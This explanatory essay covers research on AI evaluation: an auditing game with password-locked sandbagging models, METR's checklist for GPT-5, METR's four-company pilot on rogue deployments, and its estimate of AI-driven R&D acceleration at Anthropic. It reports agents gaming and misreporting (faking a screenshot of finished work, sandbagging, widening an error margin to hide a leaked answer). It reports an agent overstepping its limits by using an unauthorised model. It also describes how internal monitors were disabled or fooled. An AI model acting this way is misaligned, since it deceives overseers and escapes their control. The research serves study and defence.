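In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, a red team of three or four people trained five models and chose the tests. Some models sandbagged and the others were benign. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models sandbagged and on which tests, while a referee enforced the rules.

The sandbagging models were password-locked with a technique from Greenblatt and colleagues (2024). Such a model does badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password, which lets researchers prove that the hidden ability exists. To qualify, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 points higher on some test with its password than without it. A benign model could score at most 5 points below the model it came from.

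The teams first played a trial game with simple models. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading its outputs, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no benign model. For the final game, the red team made new models that were much harder to judge. It trained the sandbagging models to imitate a real weaker model and gave two of the benign ones odd behaviors meant to attract suspicion.

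In the first of the final's two phases, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read outputs, vary prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
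| Baobab | Benign, with an odd writing style | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged only Oak correctly in phase one. It accused all three benign models and wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In phase two it judged Cedar and Maple correctly but wrongly cleared Oak, so it finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

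The blue team's stated confidence is probably exaggerated, because the team could win only by assigning every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging. Five models are also too few to establish an error rate, since someone flipping a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time. The results on why particular methods worked or failed are more useful.

### Ten detection methods

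| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | People and AI tools read the model's outputs | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on benign models |
| Prompting | Look for prompts that raise the score | Benign models often gained as much |
| User persona attacks | Have the model write the user's messages, in case it reveals something | Sandbagging models revealed no more than benign ones |
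| Deception probes | Look for signs of dishonesty in internal activity | Picked out Cedar, with false alarms elsewhere |
| Sandbagging probes* | Look for signs of deliberate underperformance in internal activity | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing* | Add noise to the model and see whether its score rises | Small, inconsistent effect |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Break internal activity into features that people can interpret | Some suspicious features, but no clear verdict |
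| Training on the same test | Train the model on one correct solution | Restored both sandbagging models, but some benign models also gained |
| Training on another test | See whether the gain carries over | Exposed Cedar but not Oak |
| Anti-refusal training | Train the model to stop refusing requests | No gains, and most scores fell |

The researchers tried the methods marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so those results are weaker evidence of what a real evaluator could achieve.

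The blue team's black-box methods failed largely because the team didn't know what normal performance looked like. An AI tool that read the outputs flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on GPQA-Diamond as suspiciously close to 50%, as if the model were aiming for the middle. Yew was a copy of the small model the blue team used as its honest reference. Because Yew appeared to be larger, the team expected it to do better and took its ordinary mistakes for sandbagging.

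Prompting had a similar problem. The blue team tried a range of system prompts, including Bible verses, and expected large gains only from sandbagging models, but many prompts helped benign models at least as much. Different models also responded to different prompts. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did.

Probes were the best method in phase one. They indicated deception in Cedar on many tests, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. This caution was understandable, since harmless habits of style also triggered the probes in Baobab. Maple's false alarm was avoidable, because it came from calibrating the probe on a small set of ordinary conversations and disappeared when the researchers used a larger one. Later work also supports some caution. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites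 a finding by Natarajan and colleagues (2026) that probes behave differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

### Training on one correct answer

The most effective method was to train the model on a single correct solution from the test, written by a stronger model. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with its password. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking tasks, but the researchers learned this only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time to train on tasks that use tools.

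The size of the gain can be misleading. Oak scored only 13 points higher with its password, so most of its 35-point gain seems to come from ordinary learning. Benign models also learned. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on GPQA-Diamond, and the blue team still believed it was sandbagging. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves.

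It was therefore easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. Removing it is enough for many safety decisions. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers investigate this kind of training for their tests of dangerous capabilities. They still want better detection, because a model that was sandbagging on purpose would call for a different response from one that needed a better prompt.

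Training may work less well outside the game. Open-ended research tasks often have no correct solution to copy, and copying another model's solution can disrupt a reasoning model's own way of working. Password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag to achieve some goal. The latter might perform well whenever they detect that they are in training and sandbag elsewhere. Most outside evaluators have only the access of ordinary users, so they can't train a closed model.

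### Comparisons that the rules excluded

Taylor and colleagues wanted to simulate an evaluation of one untrusted model, so they barred the blue team from comparing scores between the suspect models. They also barred the team from working out which public models the suspects came from. The team's only outside reference was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be benign.

Phase one shows that reading outputs and varying prompts can fail in a single-model audit, even with many hours of work. Nobody tried comparing the models with those of other developers, so we don't know whether that would have failed too.

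The game doesn't show that comparison would succeed either. Cedar imitated a real weaker model on many tests, so it might look like an ordinary weak model even when compared with a hundred others. The red team expected this broad underperformance to make Cedar's scores look less suspicious. Oak would have been easier to detect, because it underperformed by 13 points on one test. That gap is 3.3 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 4 points, as in the invented example, but only 1.9 if it is 6.8 points.

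An evaluator might instead notice that Cedar was weak for its size. It had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) but performed like a model with 8 billion. However, Yew, which was benign, would have failed the same check. Commercial models offer better evidence because customers use them for ordinary work. If customers find a model far more capable than its test scores suggest, the evaluator has good reason to suspect the scores. Broad sandbagging would also cost a developer sales, since companies advertise their models with high scores. Selective sandbagging on dangerous capabilities is a more plausible threat from a developer, and it is also easier to catch with a baseline.

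A baseline could also help an evaluator interpret the gains from training. The blue team had little basis for judging whether Baobab's 10-point gain was normal. An evaluator who had given the same training to fifty honest models would know how much they usually improve. To raise the 35% in the earlier example to 90%, the evaluator would need a gain about 17 times as likely in a sandbagging model as in an honest one. The game had too few models to show whether training can provide evidence that strong.

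### METR's checklist for GPT-5

The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbags without being trained to may have to plan how, and an evaluator who can read its chain of thought might catch it. METR checked GPT-5's chain of thought for sandbagging when it evaluated the model in summer 2025.

In a three-week evaluation summarised in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, METR used an AI monitor to review 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But people who read some of the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach accordingly. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

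METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" of questions that an outsider couldn't settle by testing. According to the published summary, OpenAI gave these assurances:

- It had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities METR measured were consistent with the increase in training compute.
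- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
- It knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance.

These answers make the reasoning review more convincing, because only OpenAI knew whether it had trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought. If it had, finding none there would tell reviewers little. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading.

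The checklist is much weaker against a dishonest developer. A company that deliberately trained a model to fail dangerous-capability tests, as the red team did, could also lie about it in its answers. METR used the checklist again in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and said it had assumed the answers were true without verifying them. Outsiders can't easily judge how specific the GPT-5 answers were, because METR redacted details of the checklist and its exact wording. Lucas Sato, replying to a reader on METR's behalf, said the redactions did not affect its conclusions. OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a later questionnaire for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

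The Codex-Max evaluation also gives some idea of how much sandbagging a clean review can rule out. METR's monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging reasoning. It flagged seven of the 51 Codex-Max runs, and human readers judged all seven to be false alarms. If the monitor is as good on real cases and the runs are independent, up to about 7% of runs could still contain sandbagging reasoning. For the 789 runs of GPT-5, an equally good monitor would lower that limit to about 0.5%. Neither figure covers sandbagging that a model never mentions in its reasoning.

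METR's other evidence on GPT-5 came from comparing it with earlier models. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 15 minutes, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, and this fitted the long-term trend. A model that sandbagged heavily would probably have fallen below the trend, unless its real ability was far above it and it hid the jump by scoring about as well as expected. METR considered such a jump unlikely, partly because of OpenAI's answers, so this evidence also depended on OpenAI's word. METR acknowledged taking no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, and expected that more capable models might require stronger elicitation through training.

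## METR inside four companies in early 2026

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 covered one model and relied partly on OpenAI's assurances. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a more ambitious plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Companies often use their strongest models internally for months before release, so a test at release comes too late to reveal the risks of that period.

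METR tried out the plan with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and published the results on 19 May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

### From four private reports to a public one

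Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Outside evaluators often can't see the raw chain of thought, and UK AISI couldn't when it studied how GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cheated. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR combined the permitted information with public evidence in one report about all four. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy, without seeking their approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

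The companies therefore controlled whether their own secrets were disclosed but couldn't veto the public report. This gave METR more independence than it had in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could block some of its conclusions. But a company in the pilot could still withhold the evidence for a conclusion it disliked, so readers would have to trust METR without seeing that evidence.

### Means, motive and opportunity

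METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them robust. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) explains that agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the finding about small deployments applies to all four companies.

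The supporting evidence came from different numbers of companies.

| Finding | Main evidence | Companies that supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress is easy to check | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, companies' accounts of their own AI use | Several |
| Agents often cheat or exceed their instructions on hard tasks | 44 incidents from public reports, private company reports and METR's tests | Several |
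| The strongest models need written reasoning for hard tasks | Information about model architecture, tests with reasoning turned off | All four, for the architecture |
| Monitors catch many harmful actions but can be fooled | Companies' accounts of their monitoring, a three-week test from the inside | Several for the accounts, Anthropic alone for the test |

One of the benchmarks was MirrorCode, made by METR and Epoch AI, in which the agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent. 80,000 Hours gives an example of poor judgement outside software. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and in four runs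 it made nothing.

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, quotes some of the companies on their own AI use. Anthropic told METR that AI writes "a large percentage" of its code, and Google said that "almost all work that involves writing code" uses AI assistance. These statements show that more than one company uses AI heavily, but they can't show which uses it more, because Anthropic described a share of its code and Google described a share of its work.

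### Forty-four incidents

METR rated each of the 44 incidents for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (what it did to conceal its actions). In one case, an agent faked a screenshot of a web app as evidence that it had finished its task. Another agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened its own margin of error so that its result wouldn't look suspiciously precise.

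In a third case, described by 80,000 Hours, Opus 4.6 had to use an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account it was given had run out of credit. It found a free model elsewhere online and used that instead, reasoning that the scoring checked only the output. METR was concerned about a similar motive on a larger scale, where an agent might take computing power without permission because it needs more to finish a task.

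The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the incidents came from all the major AI companies, so one company's training method is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An auditor who found the same behaviour at a single company could not have ruled out that explanation.

But the 44 incidents can't be used to rank companies. There is no total number of runs to divide them by, and a company that monitors its agents closely and reports honestly will contribute more incidents than one that does neither, even if its models behave better. In July, METR proposed that companies systematically record such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Shared recording rules would make the counts easier to compare, especially if companies also reported how much their agents had worked.

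In METR's own tests, at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on its longest tasks involved cheating. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once METR made the task hard enough. The two figures have different denominators. If half of 100 runs appear to succeed and 8 of those involve cheating, then 16% of the apparent successes are false, but the agent has successfully cheated in only 8% of all runs. The 80% figure includes failed attempts at cheating and comes from one model on one task, so it can't be generalized to the industry.

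METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Outside such demonstrations, it knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents usually aimed to finish a task or appear to have finished it.

### One company's monitors

The strongest models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching a harmful plan. METR could also use information about the architecture of each company's best model, which testing alone would not have provided. It showed that none of these models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without a chain of thought. METR also received statements, similar to OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5, that the companies had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

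To test the monitors, METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model would. He disabled or fooled them with modest effort. METR believes current models would find this very hard, because monitors that also read Rein's notes would have caught him almost immediately. In another test, Anthropic's best internal models tried to distinguish 16 effective ways of defeating the monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, and did little better than chance.

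This part of the project audited only one company. An Anthropic employee had proposed it separately from the four-company exercise, and no other company's monitors went through the same test. 80,000 Hours points out that the results don't show Anthropic was unusually vulnerable, since it was only the first to invite someone in. METR's *Updates* describes a later three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their results, published in October, also included several new vulnerabilities, so Anthropic's problems were probably not unique to Anthropic.

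### Internal models and public ones

METR tested public models as well as the internal ones, so it could measure how far ahead the internal models were. Its executive summary doesn't give the size of the gap or name the internal models. According to 80,000 Hours, METR didn't say whether Claude Mythos Preview was among them.

The Decoder reports that METR, in separate work, tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That range lies entirely within the interval for Opus 4.6, which was already public, so these figures alone can't show that the unreleased model was better. A task-by-task comparison could be more precise, but METR's suite was already running out of hard tasks.

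Outsiders had to wait for that rough figure because METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. It added the early Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May. METR warns that the chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. A model that a company uses internally but never releases would not appear on it, however capable. The public baseline is therefore weakest for the models the Frontier Risk Report covered.

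### The limits METR accepted

METR says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability". A company could leave at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. Since METR wrote the private reports first, a company could apparently read an unfavourable assessment and then withdraw.

Suppose six companies join and three have a serious fault in their monitoring. If one of those three leaves, the public report will describe faults at two of five companies, or 40% instead of 50%. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know there was a sixth company.

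Nothing indicates that any company left METR's pilot. If one had, it would still be true that agents could start small rogue deployments at all four remaining companies. The reassuring half of the conclusion would be less certain, because a rogue deployment might have been able to survive at the missing company. Because companies could leave without this being disclosed, readers might also suspect companies that never joined. For example, METR names Amazon among its past partners in pilot risk assessments, but that is not evidence that Amazon took part in this one.

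Redaction was a second limit. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. This threshold suits readers who want METR's overall verdict, but it is less useful to other evaluators, who might recognise a strange behaviour from a detail that did not affect the verdict.

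METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Dropping weak claims is normally good practice, but in its summary METR mentions doing this only for unflattering ones. An evaluator who drops weak criticism but keeps weak praise will make companies look better than the evidence warrants.

The fourth limit bears most directly on comparison. METR tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". For instance, it reported that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality. If three companies' monitors caught 90% of harmful actions and the fourth company's caught 40%, that statement would be true, but customers and regulators couldn't tell which company had the problem. The fourth company would learn its own result from its private report, but it wouldn't learn that its competitors did more than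 twice as well unless METR told it.

80,000 Hours compared the companies on one safeguard. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve access to a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy the model. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but it was unclear whether it was in force by May. Meta had no such rule, as far as 80,000 Hours knew. Such a comparison shows which company needs to act, and the companies that do worse have a reason to dislike it.

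METR says it was careful because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. A reader of the summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR can test public models without their developers' involvement, as it did with DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, but testing an internal model requires the developer's cooperation.

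*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that these limits come from voluntary cooperation and that Congress should require such assessments. A legal duty to take part would prevent companies from quietly withdrawing. But it wouldn't settle how much an evaluator may publish, because a company required to share its secrets with evaluators would still have good reasons to keep them from competitors.

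### Codenames and closed teams

METR's restrictions on what its own staff can learn from one another add to the difficulty created by limits on what it publishes. METR's February 2026 description of its rules was accurate as of 17 February, the day after the pilot's assessment period began.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". Information about unreleased models is near the most restricted end. When a developer gives METR access to such a model, METR assigns it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use that name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They call the developer "playful-panda lab". Only researchers working on an evaluation can run the model and see its outputs.

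METR handles its software similarly. Its agents, which are part of its test harness, are public, and its core team can read the code that analyses results. But for each evaluation, METR makes copies of both that only the people working on that evaluation can open.

Other rules keep non-public results out of ordinary conversation. Staff may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomous tasks, but only if public information supports it. Except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability. New staff practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview. They learn that even saying "we don't have access to that model" can reveal something, because a later refusal to answer would then suggest that METR does have access.

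### A pattern that two teams could miss

In another invented example, two METR teams test unreleased models from different companies, with 200 runs each. A monitor looks for signs that the model has tampered with the clock that times its program. It gives a false alarm in about 1% of runs, so each team expects about two false alarms, but each gets five alarms.

If the model never tampers with the clock, five or more alarms in 200 runs will occur about 5% of the time, so either team could reasonably blame chance and not investigate further. Ten or more false alarms in both teams' 400 runs combined would occur only about 0.8% of the time. Someone who saw both results would probably read the flagged runs closely, but a researcher on one team can't see the other model's outputs and might not know the other test exists.

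Keeping the teams separate can also hide mistakes in the tests. If both models fail the same task in the same odd way, each team may record a weakness in its own model, while someone with both sets of outputs would suspect that the task was broken. Results from public models, which METR has less reason to restrict, should reveal some of these faults, but not when a task is so hard that no public model gets far enough to reach the fault.

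METR hasn't published an example of a pattern that it missed in this way, and the rules allow some workarounds. The same person might work on both evaluations. METR can also reuse what it learns about a company in later work on that company. For example, in a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) used non-public information from an earlier review. Using a lesson from Anthropic at OpenAI requires more care, because the lesson may be one of Anthropic's secrets.

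Methods are the easiest things to share. METR shares its methodology, tasks and infrastructure more widely among its staff, and eventually publishes much of it. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) says it improved the automated monitors that look for cheating and deliberate underperformance in its evaluations. If the first team had recognised the tampering, it could have added a better check to the shared monitor without naming the model, and the second team would have benefited.

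This works only after someone has recognised the pattern. In the example, five alarms weren't enough to convince either team, so neither would have built the check. If one team improves its secret copy of the code, others benefit only if someone moves the change to the shared version. A very specific check could also reveal what an unreleased model had done.

### Why companies want the walls

Without protections like these, companies would probably refuse to give METR this much access. The four participants are competitors, and knowing a rival's unreleased capabilities or evaluation dates could help a company time its own release. Taking part was voluntary, so a company that doubted METR's discretion could have declined. Without access to unreleased models, an evaluator would have much less to compare, even if its staff could share everything with each other.

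Leaks are also a realistic danger. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. Separate teams and codenames limit the damage of a successful attack, since one stolen account should expose only one evaluation.

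These are strong reasons to keep secrets from competitors and the public, but weaker reasons to keep METR's teams from sharing what they have seen with each other. Some METR staff had to combine information from all four companies to write the joint assessment, and the companies accepted this. METR has also gained better terms on one point since the pilot. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

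METR could go further and clear two or three people to read the flagged runs from every evaluation, under codenames, and tell the teams when a pattern recurs. In the clock example, they would have seen all ten alarms. The companies would have to accept that a leak from this group could expose all of them.

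## METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, with and without other developers

METR's next large project examined one company in more depth than the four-company pilot had. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic, and they published their assessment on 5 November.

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of the data, which also includes forecasts of a future model's results. METR took no payment, but Anthropic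 supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

METR had already found that reading a company's report was not enough. In May it reviewed Anthropic's argument that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. It considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and whose questions were too coarse, and it had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire and a single interview.

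Even the new assessment had limits. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to run the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own benchmark scores for those models and could not repeat the tests to check them for mistakes.

### How a capability index works

The main public evidence in the assessment is a capability index called AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index uses a logistic curve to relate a model's ability to its score on each benchmark:

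expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*a* − *d*)))

Here *a* is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is a slope that describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

An evaluator has to estimate all these numbers from the scores. Suppose three invented models take two benchmarks.

| Model | Easy benchmark (%) | Hard benchmark (%) | Ability |
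|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 73 | 12 | 1 |
| C | 88 | 50 | 2 |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the evaluator can set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A's score of 50% then corresponds to an ability of 0, and B's 73% to an ability of 1. The evaluator can work out from their scores on the hard benchmark that its difficulty and slope are both about 2.

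None of this is possible with B alone, because an evaluator can't separate ability from test difficulty using one model's scores. Adding A puts both models on one scale, but the formula would fit almost any four scores. C provides the first real check, because its 88% on the easy benchmark implies an ability of 2, which predicts 50% on the hard one. If C scored 20% there, its residual would be −30 points, and the evaluator would know that something was wrong with the model, the harness or the formula.

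An evaluator who tests *M* models on *B* benchmarks gets *M* × *B* scores and must estimate *M* + 2*B* − 2 unknowns from them. With two benchmarks, one model gives two scores for three unknowns, two models give four scores for four unknowns, and three models give six scores for five unknowns. A real index uses far more models and benchmarks, so it has many more scores than unknowns, and the evaluator can use the extra scores to check the fit.

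An index can also measure the speed of progress better than a single benchmark can. B leads A by 23 points on the easy benchmark and 10 on the hard one, while C leads B by 15 points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one. Neither benchmark alone would show that the two steps in ability are equal.

Scores near 100% make an index less reliable, because a small error in the score has a large effect on the estimate of ability. On the logistic curve, going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as much extra ability as going from 50% to 51%. Bot Mutiny reports that METR listed the growing number of near-maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks as one reason its estimate could be wrong.

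### Growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate

METR estimated that the index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

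This assumption determines the shape of the curve. If a model answers every question below its level of ability, its score is the share of questions below that level. A logistic curve then implies that most questions are of medium difficulty. Suppose models A, B and C came out a year apart and scored 50%, 73% and 88% on the easy benchmark, and the evaluator has no other scores.

| Assumed spread of difficulty | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C | Second year's growth relative to the first |
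|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 23 | 15 | 0.65 |
| Logistic | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cauchy (more questions at the extremes) | 0.88 | 1.64 | 1.9 |

The same three scores are consistent with progress having slowed, stayed steady or nearly doubled in speed. Combining many benchmarks narrows this range, but much of it remains in METR's results.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The judgement rested partly on evidence METR could not publish, and the team was not unanimous.

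The unreleased models helped METR distinguish a lasting change from a one-time jump. METR dated each of them by when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone fit a jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but the internal ones do not. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a mixture of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data quite well.

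### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

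In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A twelvefold gain for researchers is consistent with a doubling in the company's progress, and Ajeya Cotra explains why the two numbers should differ in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

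In Cotra's simple model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose compute used to supply 40% of the growth and better methods 60%. If total growth doubles while growth from compute stays the same, methods must supply 160% of the original growth, about 2.7 times as much as before. Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute doesn't grow any faster, labour must become about 7 times (2.7²) as productive.

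Cotra's own range is about 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 because further improvements get harder to find. This is close to what staff reported, but it's weak confirmation because the result depends heavily on the assumed shares, and METR warned in its May review that such surveys are hard to answer accurately.

### Adding other developers' models

The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Both figures are growth since October 2025 divided by growth in the earlier period. The 1.4 does not mean that Anthropic is improving 1.4 times as fast as its competitors, or that each competitor has sped up by 1.4 times.

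A small lead by another company could produce a gap of this size. dprkay gives the recent trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15. At those rates, Anthropic's best model would have gained 24 points from March 2024 to October 2025 and 29 in the year after. Suppose a rival was level with Anthropic at the start and end but 4 points ahead in October 2025, which is about seven weeks of progress at the current rate. A trend through the best model from any company would then rise 28 points in the first 19 months and 25 in the next 12. Growth would go from about 18 points a year to 25, a ratio of 1.4.

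Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case growth started from a higher level than the scores showed and the 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores overstate their models' ability and adding them makes the estimate for Anthropic worse.

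An evaluator could tell these explanations apart with two experiments. The first would re-run the 2024 and 2025 models from Anthropic and its rivals with the same good harness, to see whether Anthropic's old scores were unusually low. The second would give the same models new, unpublished tasks, to see whether the rivals' scores depended on familiar benchmarks. If the rivals did worse relative to Anthropic on the new tasks, tuning would be the better explanation. Results on Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks suggest tuning, since Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on them even though the two roughly tied on Epoch's index. But both models are recent, and the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 also depends on older ones.

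Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a third explanation, based on comparing companies. Nostalgebraist argues that growth in Epoch's index roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but not until late 2025 for Anthropic's. Anthropic may therefore have got the same boost from training models to reason, but later. This would explain the 1.4 without either of METR's readings, because the earlier period would already include OpenAI's faster growth.

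This is a serious objection to the view that AI assistance is the main cause. OpenAI also uses AI heavily in its own work, so if AI assistance were enough to double a company's progress, OpenAI's progress should have sped up a second time. According to nostalgebraist, the public data show only one speedup at each company, though the data are sparse and leave out OpenAI's unreleased models. METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but believes AI is the main reason progress is still fast. Its reasons for believing this are redacted. A similar study inside OpenAI would be the best test, because it could show whether progress on the company's internal models had sped up again.

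### A claim of less than two

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also said an overall speed-up above 2 was "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

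Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because no measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish the two. A reader of the public version could easily have thought the true figure was 1.3. Other companies' results would not have revealed the problem. METR needed the private report, and even then it was checking Anthropic's wording against Anthropic's own numbers.

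"Twice as fast" can also mean either twice as fast as in the past or twice as fast as the work would go without AI. METR's 1.9 uses the first meaning, while Benzinga describes Anthropic's claim as using the second. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, progress without it would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old rate. Progress with AI would then be 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6 times as fast as without it. So "almost 2" and "well below 2" could both be correct for the same company.

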